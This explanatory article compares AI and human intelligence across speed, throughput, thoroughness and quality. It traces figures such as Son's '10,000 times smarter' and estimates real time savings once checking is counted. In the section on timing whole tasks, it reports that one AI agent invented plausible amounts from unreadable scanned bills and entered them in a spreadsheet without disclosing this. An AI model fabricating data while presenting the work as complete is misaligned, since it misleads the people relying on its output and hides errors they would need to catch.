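# How far AI systems exceed human intelligence: speed, thoroughness and how the gap is measured

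## What is being compared when AI is called smarter than people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as writing, programming, proving theorems or interpreting pictures. People have compared machine and human intelligence since the field began, and some public figures now put the machines ahead by a factor of ten, ten thousand or even a hundred million. Some of the evidence seems contradictory. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a leading programming contest, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). Four months later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models from several companies failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture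 had no steam rising from them.

Both results are accurate, but they concern different systems and different tasks. The word "smarter" is loose enough to fit the first result, yet it makes the second sound impossible.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models also accept images, which the software first converts into another kind of token.

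An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. The software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called its scaffold, or harness, and it can change a result a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a test in which agents have to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The testers also allowed different amounts of reasoning effort in the two runs, but the higher score came from the lower setting, so the harness probably explains most of the difference.

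That test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is how a particular group of people scored on the same tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 85 picture questions of 17 kinds, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. An answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. The human baseline is the average score of three people, 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5 (older than GPT-6 Astra), got 9 of the 85 right, or 10.6%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%.

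### Four meanings of "smarter"

Someone who calls an AI system smarter than people may mean that it finishes a task sooner (speed), that many copies of it finish more tasks (throughput), that it does the task more completely (thoroughness), or that it can do something people cannot do at all (quality).

Speed and throughput are easy to confuse because both produce large multiples. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to write a report and an AI system needs 48 minutes. The system is ten times as fast. If a company runs a thousand copies of it, together they write 10,000 reports in the time the analyst takes to write one. Their throughput is 10,000 times the analyst's, but the time one system takes to write one report, called latency, is still 48 minutes, so each system is still only ten times as fast.

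Running more copies of an AI system shortens a job only as far as the job can be split into parts. If eight hours of a ten-hour job can be divided among many workers and the other two hours must run in sequence, a thousand workers need 2 + 8/1,000 hours, or just over two hours. A thousand times as many workers finish the job only about five times faster, and adding more can never bring it under two hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the everyday example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

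Throughput matters more for software than for people because software is easy to copy. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator can duplicate an AI system along with everything in its memory, and can start, stop and resume the copies at will. An employer who wants a second human analyst has to find or train one.

Thoroughness is how completely a system covers what a task requires, how well it checks its work, and how consistently it does both. Speed is little evidence of any of these. Kelly's team arranged their easy questions in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. The single-try scores are relevant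 to a user who can check each answer, but the lower score is closer to what matters to someone who wants to hand over the task without checking the answers.

Quality, in the sense used here, means solving what the other side cannot solve at any speed. It is the most impressive of the four and by far the hardest to establish. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. No person had managed this in more than 160 years, which looks like a difference in quality. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also describes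 a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through it when Alpöge's proof came out. If it holds, the problem was within human reach after all, and AI's contribution was to get there sooner. (Alpöge's proof was itself joint work, so it is awkward evidence about what a machine can do alone.)

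The programming contest is ambiguous in the same way, because a contest with a time limit does not distinguish people who are slow from people who are unable. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that all 12 human finalists failed to solve the same two of the five algorithmic problems in the seven hours allowed. The AI solved one of those two early on, but The Decoder reports that the other was the last problem it solved, more than three hours into the contest. In the contest's second division, entrants try to get the best score they can on an open-ended problem. Przemysław Dębiak, who won that division in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, the AI's lead in that division was in speed.

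### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom drew a similar distinction, and much later writing on the subject uses his terms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the work they can do. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing Bostrom's book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, illustrated all three with Einstein. A speed superintelligence would take an hour to get from first thoughts about space and time to general relativity, which took Einstein a decade. A collective superintelligence would be a team of Einsteins. Koch illustrated quality with the gap between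 Einstein and someone with a severe intellectual disability.

Speed and quality correspond directly to two of the meanings above. Collective superintelligence is close to throughput, but it also depends on how the work is organised. A thousand copies writing unrelated reports have high throughput, but they amount to a collective superintelligence only if their work combines into something better than existing minds and organisations produce. Thoroughness has no form of its own in Bostrom's scheme, perhaps because a system can achieve it through any of the three forms, by using extra speed for checking, dividing the material among copies, or being better at noticing what is wrong.

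Bostrom argued that the three forms differ mainly in what they can do directly. Given time, each could build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This long-run claim assumes that enough ordinary thinking eventually adds up to the extraordinary kind. Readers debated that assumption in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*. One said that, by his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists had grown. He blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, answered that the easy discoveries had already been made and that each of his own experiments had to be harder than the last. Neither had data that could show which explanation was right, and an unpublished count is weak evidence. Under either explanation, discoveries do not increase in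 proportion to the number of minds working on them.

### Four blanks to fill

Checking the claim that AI is smarter than people requires knowing which system is being compared with which people, on what task and under what conditions.

The AI system being compared is a particular model in a particular scaffold, and strong results on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5 led most reasoning and coding leaderboards in mid-2026, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it solved only 3.5% of their picture questions, a third of GPT-5.5's score. The people it is compared with may be passers-by, professionals, or the dozen best in the world, as at AtCoder, and an AI system can easily outperform one of these groups but not another.

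Most headlines name tasks too broadly, and even "seeing" is not specific enough. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, scores 21 abilities separately. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright among the models in 11 of them, but it trails Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception, and no model scores above 50.0% on the visual reasoning items.

The conditions of a comparison include the time limit, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and whether participants may look things up. At AtCoder, the OpenAI system had no internet access, but it had a small harness that let it use extra computing power on a problem. Human contestants have no obvious equivalent to this harness.

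Whether an AI agent or a person does better on a task can depend on the time limit alone. Suppose a property firm has 300 pages of leases containing 20 clauses that conflict with one another. It asks an AI agent and an experienced lawyer to find them, and gives each an hour. The agent reads everything and finds 17, while the lawyer gets through 60 pages and finds 4. If the firm gives them a week instead, the lawyer reads the whole file twice and finds all 20 without help. The agent rereads the file many times but still finds only 17, because the other three depend on a hand-drawn plan that it misreads every time. The agent is faster and the lawyer more thorough, so which one the firm should call "smarter" depends on when it needs the answer.

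### What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence also compare machines with people, usually across a very wide range of abilities and by a large margin. In the classic definition, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

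Good's argument depends on the word "all", since a machine that outdid everyone at everything except designing machines would not start an intelligence explosion. The argument also compares the machine with a single person, however clever, whereas large organisations build advanced computers. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still be less capable than the company that made it. Copying the machine may close that gap, but then the argument depends on the copies' collective ability as well as the ability of each one.

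In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The accompanying text describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". A system that beat everyone at two thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would be superintelligent by the press release's definition but far from it by the petition's. It is also unclear how to count the tasks.

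Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set an even higher standard. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all such tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a cut-off the team could in principle build an ASI first and let it solve the problem.

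| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | any individual, however clever | all intellectual activities | none given |
| Future of Life Institute petition | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | none given |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | virtually all tasks and domains | ten years and 2010 technology for the people; a tenth of the time or less for the AI |

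"All humans" can mean each person individually or everyone combined. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, used the second meaning when he gave CBS News the example of AI that is smarter than all eight billion people together. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. She was speaking of breadth, so neither a win at a programming contest nor a miscounted mug settles whether she is right.

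The definitions can also classify the same system differently. One example is a million copies of a model that is as good as a competent professional in every field but not better than the best specialist in any. Each copy on its own fails Good's test and the petition's. If the copies work together well enough, they could qualify as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Under the DeepMind researchers' definition, the million copies may count as one ASI, but only if together they outdo those tens of thousands of experts on virtually everything.

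## Where do figures such as "10,000 times smarter" come from?

People who quote a multiple seldom say which system they are comparing with which people, or on what task. Many of the best-known figures do not compare performance on tasks. Some compare the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain, by switching speed or total computing power. Others are forecasts, and a few are figures of speech.

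### Masayoshi Son's changing multiples

The most quoted figure comes from Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and major backer of OpenAI. Son has predicted superhuman computers since at least 2010, and he based his early predictions on the number of cells in the brain. In the 30-year vision that SoftBank published in 2010, he treated brain cells and transistors, the tiny switches on a computer chip, as the same kind of device because both are either on or off. He put the human cerebrum at about 30 billion cells and used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to calculate that a single chip would pass that number in 2018. He also predicted, Quartz reports, that in 100 years people would look like single-celled amoebas beside computers, and he based that prediction on brain-cell counts too.

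By 2015, Son was using IQ to compare AI with humans. Slides from SoftBank (2015) give the average person an IQ of 100, Einstein 190, Leonardo da Vinci 205 and artificial intelligence 10,000. SoftBank also projected that the number of transistors on a chip would grow a million-fold in 30 years, from 3 billion in 2010 to 3 quadrillion in 2040. Son repeated the forecast at a trade show in February 2017, and Futurism reports that he reached the IQ figure by comparing neurons with transistors.

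The two sets of numbers give very different ratios. Three quadrillion transistors to 30 billion neurons is 100,000 to one, while an IQ of 10,000 is only 100 times the average, and IQ scores do not support that kind of division anyway. Connecting the two ratios would require a rule for how intelligence grows with the number of switches, which a count of switches does not provide. The neuron count is also doubtful, since many estimates put it at 86 billion, as Futurism points out. Press accounts of the speech also differ by a factor of ten. Fortune (2017) reported an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for people, but *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported 1,000 times the IQ of the average human.

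In October 2023 Son changed the comparison from one person to all of humanity. He told a SoftBank conference that AGI would arrive within ten years, and according to Reuters (2023) he expected it to be ten times as intelligent as all people combined. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, writes that Son promised the tenfold lead by 2030, but reports no basis for the claim.

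Eight months later, at SoftBank's annual meeting, Son now described AGI as at most ten times as capable as one person, which he called the level of a genius. The new figure of 10,000 was for ASI. According to the Japanese transcript, SoftBank's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he told shareholders that he had chosen the number himself because it was how he pictured ASI, and that he thought nobody else had put a number on it. He added that 100 would do too, since a genius would be no match for ASI either way. In his signed message to investors of the same date, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) introduced the figure as "my view" and gave no derivation. He used the same number for road accidents, which he thought ASI could cut to a ten-thousandth of today's level. English coverage such as Daniel (2024), *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put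 on Earth*, omits the remark about 100, and the 10,000 reads there like an ordinary technical forecast.

In 2023 Son used the goldfish to stand for people who refuse to use AI, but he has since changed the comparison. In December 2025 he told the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, that the human brain is 10,000 times ahead of a goldfish's and that ASI will be 10,000 times smarter than people, so that "we become fish". AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) mentions no neuron count. If he was comparing neuron counts, a goldfish would need about 3 million neurons by his earlier figure for humans, or 8.6 million by the usual one. It seems likelier that he started with the 10,000 he had already chosen for ASI and picked an animal to fit it.

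So Son did use neuron counts, but for his earlier forecasts. By his own account, the 10,000 was a choice.

### Transistors against neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also arrived at 10,000, and they did it with arithmetic that anyone can check. Their figure is about speed, though, and says nothing about how good the thinking is. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the fact that transistors can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Taking one billion for the transistor, the steps are:

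- 10⁹ switches per second ÷ 10² spikes per second = 10⁷, so a transistor is ten million times as fast as a neuron.
- 10⁷ ÷ 10³ = 10⁴, if imitating a single spike takes 1,000 transistor operations one after another.

Bostrom had made the first of these comparisons in *Superintelligence*, using a peak of 200 spikes per second for the neuron and 2 billion cycles per second (2 GHz) for the processor. Both numbers are twice those used by Yudkowsky and Soares, so the ratio is the same seven orders of magnitude. They reduced it by three orders of magnitude as a safety margin, but Bostrom did not.

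Whether that margin is wide enough depends on the assumed 1,000 sequential operations per spike. If a spike took a million, the machine would be only ten times as fast, and at ten million it would have no advantage. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares defend 1,000 as generous because it allows for a spike whose strength changes at 999 points along its path, each change depending on the one before. They count only sequential operations because circuits can do the rest in parallel without taking longer. They also reject the on-or-off picture of the neuron that Son had relied on, since real spikes vary in how they rise and fade.

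They add a caveat that people who repeat the figure tend to leave out. The calculation estimates what is physically possible, using present-day transistors as a lower bound, and does not predict how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. It also covers only how a neuron passes on a spike, not how it first "decides" whether to fire. They know of no consensus on how many transistors it would take to reproduce that decision. They would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 operations in sequence, but that is a guess.

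### Clock speed and thinking speed

This arithmetic does not describe how a language model runs on an actual chip. When Erdil (2024) worked that out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, most of the seven-orders-of-magnitude difference disappeared.

GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, go through about a billion clock cycles a second. A model works by multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and each multiplication takes far longer than one cycle because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory and get each job started. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, a matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes around 100. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. One token therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds,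 and the next token can't start until it is finished.

The model therefore produces about 50 tokens a second, which Erdil says is not far from human reading speed. Each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 20 million ticks at a billion ticks a second. Someone comparing clock speeds would count those ticks as 20 million steps of thought, although the model has taken only one. GPUs can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this raises throughput without reducing latency.

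Erdil concluded that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. That went too far, and in the discussion under his post he softened it to say that AI can think faster than people, but not by seven orders of magnitude. He estimated that a fast typist produces about one word a second and a model about 20 (closer to 38, at three quarters of a word per token), a lead of one to two orders of magnitude. For multiplying 32-bit whole numbers, he put the computer's lead at ten orders of magnitude or more. The lead depends heavily on the task, so clock speed can't measure it for every task. Erdil also argued that speed without quality means little. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, yet he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a hard problem.

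Erdil's limit of 20 milliseconds per token has not held either. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern starts from a 2025 demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a version of Meta's Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's figure. Gwern then lists ways to go faster, including shortening the model's reasoning, removing unneeded parts of the network, running chips faster with better cooling, and building the model's weights (its learned numbers) directly into the circuits. With all of them combined, Gwern would not be surprised to see a programming task go from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. This is an informed guess, and the 150-fold speedup it implies is still far below ten million.

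Several people who replied to Erdil thought the hardware leaves far more room than this. One pointed out that multiplying two matrices of width N needs only on the order of log N sequential steps if enough circuits share the work. For a width of 10,000, that is a dozen or so steps, compared with 100,000 ticks for Erdil's multiplication. Another noted that a processor dissipates roughly 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about a hundredth of a watt in the same volume, so anyone who learned to run the brain's computations in silicon could use much more power for them than biology does.

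An engineer who works on AI chips estimated that giving each of the 175 billion weights in a model the size of GPT-3 its own multiplying circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, an Nvidia GPU. The engineer also estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that because signals travel no faster than light, a slab of silicon a kilometre or more across could not run on a single fast clock. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over thousands of chips linked by optical fibre, but Erdil thought this would cause similar delays, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

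Erdil is right about existing machines, and his argument refutes the claim that today's AI thinks millions of times faster than people. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about what transistors allow. Their figure of 10,000 remains possible, but nobody has shown how to build a machine that reaches it.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Erdil prefers to compare total computing capacity, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. He puts the human brain at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same as one H100 chip, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. All of humanity would then have a capacity of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. He thinks AI could fairly be called faster "in some important sense" once the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than that.

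The brain's capacity is harder to estimate than a chip's. Engineers can measure a chip's capacity by running calculations on it, but nobody can do that with a brain, so researchers multiply quantities they know only roughly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts signals passing between neurons rather than arithmetic operations. The brain has about 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Multiplying the low figures together, then the high ones, gives 18 trillion to 640 trillion signals a second, a 35-fold range that comes mostly from the firing rate.

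Other assumptions widen the range. One commenter on Erdil's post multiplied 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 1,000 time steps a second, and got 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Matching one person would then take 43 H100s, compared with one in Erdil's estimate. If each signal in AI Impacts' count takes one arithmetic operation, the highest of these estimates is nearly 5,000 times the lowest, mainly because the commenter counted every moment at which a connection could carry a signal, while AI Impacts counted only the signals that neurons actually send.

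Estimates of the brain's capacity also depend on what counts as an operation. AI Impacts counts signals because scientists do not know in detail how the brain represents its computations. It leaves out whatever happens inside a neuron and acknowledges that this may make its figure too low. Another commenter pointed out that an estimate could also be too high. Simulating a brain may take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a different method might produce the same results with fewer operations, as a pocket calculator does for multiplication. Any claim that a computer has so many times the capacity of a brain is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude, even without considering how the computer uses that capacity.

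### The supercomputer that is 120 million times faster

One of the largest multiples in circulation appears in *Genesis* (2024), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain. The review gives no source for the number, and its origin has not been traced.

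The number is very unlikely to refer to computing capacity, unless the book used a much smaller figure for the brain. With Erdil's estimate for the brain, the average supercomputer would need the power of 120 million H100s. A commenter on his post cited a projection that 2 million H100s would ship in 2024, the year the book came out. Even with the lowest estimate above, 18 trillion operations a second, one machine would need slightly more than that year's projected supply.

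Comparisons between components easily produce numbers this large. The chip engineer got 89 million by comparing the time light takes to cross a metre of optical fibre with a human reaction time of 300 milliseconds. The figure in *Genesis* probably has a similar origin. If so, Erdil's objection applies fully to it, because "faster than the human brain" then describes only the wiring, which doesn't show how soon the machine would finish a piece of work.

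### Ten to a hundred times, and the wait for the physical world

The smallest of the well-known figures comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the "powerful AI" that he thinks may be only a year or two away as millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and each working at "roughly 10–100x human speed". The range is part of his definition of powerful AI, carried over from an earlier essay, and he neither derives it nor keeps to it strictly. In one later sentence, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" but has them take only ten cognitive actions for each human one.

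Still, the range is believable. It includes the speed advantage over a typist that Erdil calculated from 2024 hardware, and one of Erdil's critics independently expected future AI to think and act at least 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Measurements are needed to show whether the advantage extends beyond producing text to completing whole pieces of work.

Amodei also says that such a system may have to wait for the physical world, or for other software, to respond, a limit that the larger figures leave out. A commenter on Erdil's post gives the example of designing a new engine. Suppose an AI does ten years of design work in a day and comes up with 1,000 candidates. Factories need a month to make them all in parallel, and testing takes another month even with methods that compress years of wear into weeks. If a solid design takes ten such rounds, the project lasts about 20 months, compared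 with 100 years for human engineers. That is 60 times as fast (the commenter rounds it to 50). Making the AI a million times faster would save only about ten days of design time. Amdahl's law applies here too, because manufacturing and testing are the part of the job that can't be divided up.

Another commenter objected that a fast enough AI would avoid slow experiments by writing better simulations. The reply was that the simulations would need data from slow experiments, at least at first. The AI would still have to wait a good deal in medicine and engineering, but hardly at all in pure mathematics.

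### Sorting the figures

| Figure | Source | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million times faster | Bostrom | component speed | a 2 GHz processor against a neuron firing 200 times a second |
| 10,000 times faster | Yudkowsky and Soares | component speed | the same ratio, less a factor of 1,000 for the work of each spike |
| 120 million times faster | *Genesis* | probably component speed | untraced |
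| one H100 to one brain | Erdil | computing capacity | about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each |
| IQ of 10,000 | Son, 2015 and 2017 | forecast | counts of transistors and neurons, with no rule linking them to IQ |
| 10 times all of humanity | Son, 2023 | forecast | none reported |
| 10,000 times smarter | Son, 2024 | forecast | his own choice |
| people as goldfish | Son, 2025 | metaphor | none reported |
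| 10 to 100 times human speed | Amodei | forecast | part of a definition, not derived |

The two figures of 10,000 in the table agree by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. Son was predicting how smart a future system will be, and he said that a figure of 100 would have been enough. Yudkowsky and Soares were estimating how fast a machine could run human-style thoughts, and would have got 100,000 if they had allowed 100 operations per spike.

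## How much faster do AI systems do intellectual work?

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is about right for how fast current models produce text. It is usually too high for finished work, because someone has to explain the task, wait while the system reasons and runs programs, check the output and redo whatever is wrong. Estimates that include the checking and redoing are mostly between one and three times human speed, and in one randomised trial AI tools made people slower.

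### Words per second

Leading models produce roughly 50 to 70 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 38 words in the time a quick typist writes one. People speak about two and a half words a second and read about four silently, so the model is 15 times as fast as a speaker and nine times as fast as a reader. Erdil's remark that 50 tokens a second is not far from reading speed overstates how fast people read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. At that maximum, a model that normally produces 50 tokens a second would write about 94 times as fast as the typist, close to the top of Amodei's range.

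Part of that output never reaches the user. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Michalowski explains in *The cost of thinking* that the tokens for these steps only keep track of the model's own computation. She reports that, in an experiment at MIT, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues gave reasoning models and human volunteers the same problems, of seven types. The longer a problem took people, the more tokens the models used on it. Simple arithmetic took people little time and the models few tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took a lot of both. The models therefore slow down on much the same problems as people do.

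The delay before an answer begins can cancel nearly all of the speed advantage. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the wait before the first token of the answer at 3 seconds on the lowest and 200 seconds on the highest. An answer of 300 words, or 400 tokens, then takes 8 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. The user therefore has the full answer after 11 seconds on the lowest setting, or 27 words a second, and after 208 seconds on the highest, or 1.4 words a second, which is barely faster than the typist.

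That comparison understates the model's relative speed, because the typist is only typing, and nobody composes a legal brief at one word a second. The extra effort also improves the model's answers, up to a point. On the company's index of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on the lowest setting at 3.1 minutes per task, 52 on the middle one at 6.6 minutes, and 57 on the highest at 19.2 minutes, so moving from the middle setting to the highest adds five points but nearly triples the time.

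Agents also have to wait for their tools. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix a bug and an agent needs one minute, but the project's tests take nine minutes to run either way. The programmer finishes in 69 minutes and the agent in 10, so the agent is only about seven times as fast overall, even though it wrote the fix 60 times as fast. If its first fix fails, it has to wait another nine minutes for the tests.

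### Timing whole tasks

Even a fast model can take a long time on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, a time estimated from simulated delays. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write 90,000 words in that time, about the length of a novel. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, nearly twice as long. These figures compare two models, so they don't show whether either is faster than a person.

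In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people and AI agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or making a company's landing page. For each task they hired three qualified freelancers, 48 in all, who could use any software they liked. Four agent set-ups attempted all 16 tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on each of two models. The researchers recorded the actions and screens of both the people and the agents, and used programs to check the work at several stages.

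On tasks that people and agents both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. They needed 11.7 minutes for every 100 that people needed, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. (The paper's introduction also gives 96.6%, but that is the reduction in the number of actions. An agent can enter a whole file in one action, while a person's typing counts as many.)

Comparing only the jobs that both sides finished is reasonable for timing, but it selects the work that agents are good at. Over all the tasks, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The recipient would have had to check the spreadsheet against the bills, and the figure of 8.5 leaves out that time.

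Dividing the work between a person and an AI agent worked better in at least one case. The agent Manus failed at some data analysis because it got stuck looking for the files. When a person found the files first, Manus produced a correct result, and the analysis took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone, which is about three times as fast.

### The cost of checking

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, includes enough timings to estimate how much time checking takes. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned real pieces of their work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and human experts graded a subset of 220. A grader from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. The blinding was imperfect, because models have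 recognisable styles and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average. They reported these times themselves, and other experts checked them. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast. But graders preferred its work to the professional's only 39.0% of the time. Grading a piece of work took them 109 minutes on average.

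Suppose an expert gives a task to a model and reviews the result. If it is not good enough, she does the whole task herself. Count all times as fractions of the time she would need on her own. The model takes m, her review takes r, and she accepts the result with probability w. She pays for the model's time and the review in every case, and she pays the full time of 1 whenever she rejects the result, which happens with probability 1 − w. Her expected time is therefore

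m + r + (1 − w)

and her speedup is 1 divided by that sum. If the model is a hundred times as fast as she is (m = 0.01), the review takes a quarter of the time the task would (r = 0.25) and she accepts half the results (w = 0.5), the sum is 0.76. The hundredfold speedup has become 1.3.

For GPT-5 on GDPval, m is 0.011, r is 0.27 and 1 − w is 0.61. They add up to 0.89, a speedup of 1.12. Patwardhan and colleagues did the same calculation for three older OpenAI models:

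| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speedup without review | With review, one try | With review, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest model but saves the least time, and using it actually makes the task take longer. Using a model saves time only if the share of results the expert accepts is larger than the share of the normal task time spent running the model and reviewing its output. If review takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task alone, the expert has to accept a little over 27% of the results to break even.

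The last column assumes that the expert asks the model to try again instead of doing the task herself. Her expected time is then (m + r)/w, which is 0.72 for GPT-5. The calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this overestimates her time, since she would improve her instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. It could also underestimate her time, because a model may fail some tasks every time.

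Improving the quality of a model's work saves the expert much more time than making the model faster. If GPT-5 ran 2.5 times as fast, the speedup with one try would rise only from 1.12 to 1.13. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9% on GDPval, according to AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), though that score may include ties, which GPT-5's 39.0% leaves out. If GPT-5.5 took as long to run as GPT-5 and its work took as long to review, the speedup would be about 2.3. Even if the expert accepted all of a model's work, she would be only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes reading each piece.

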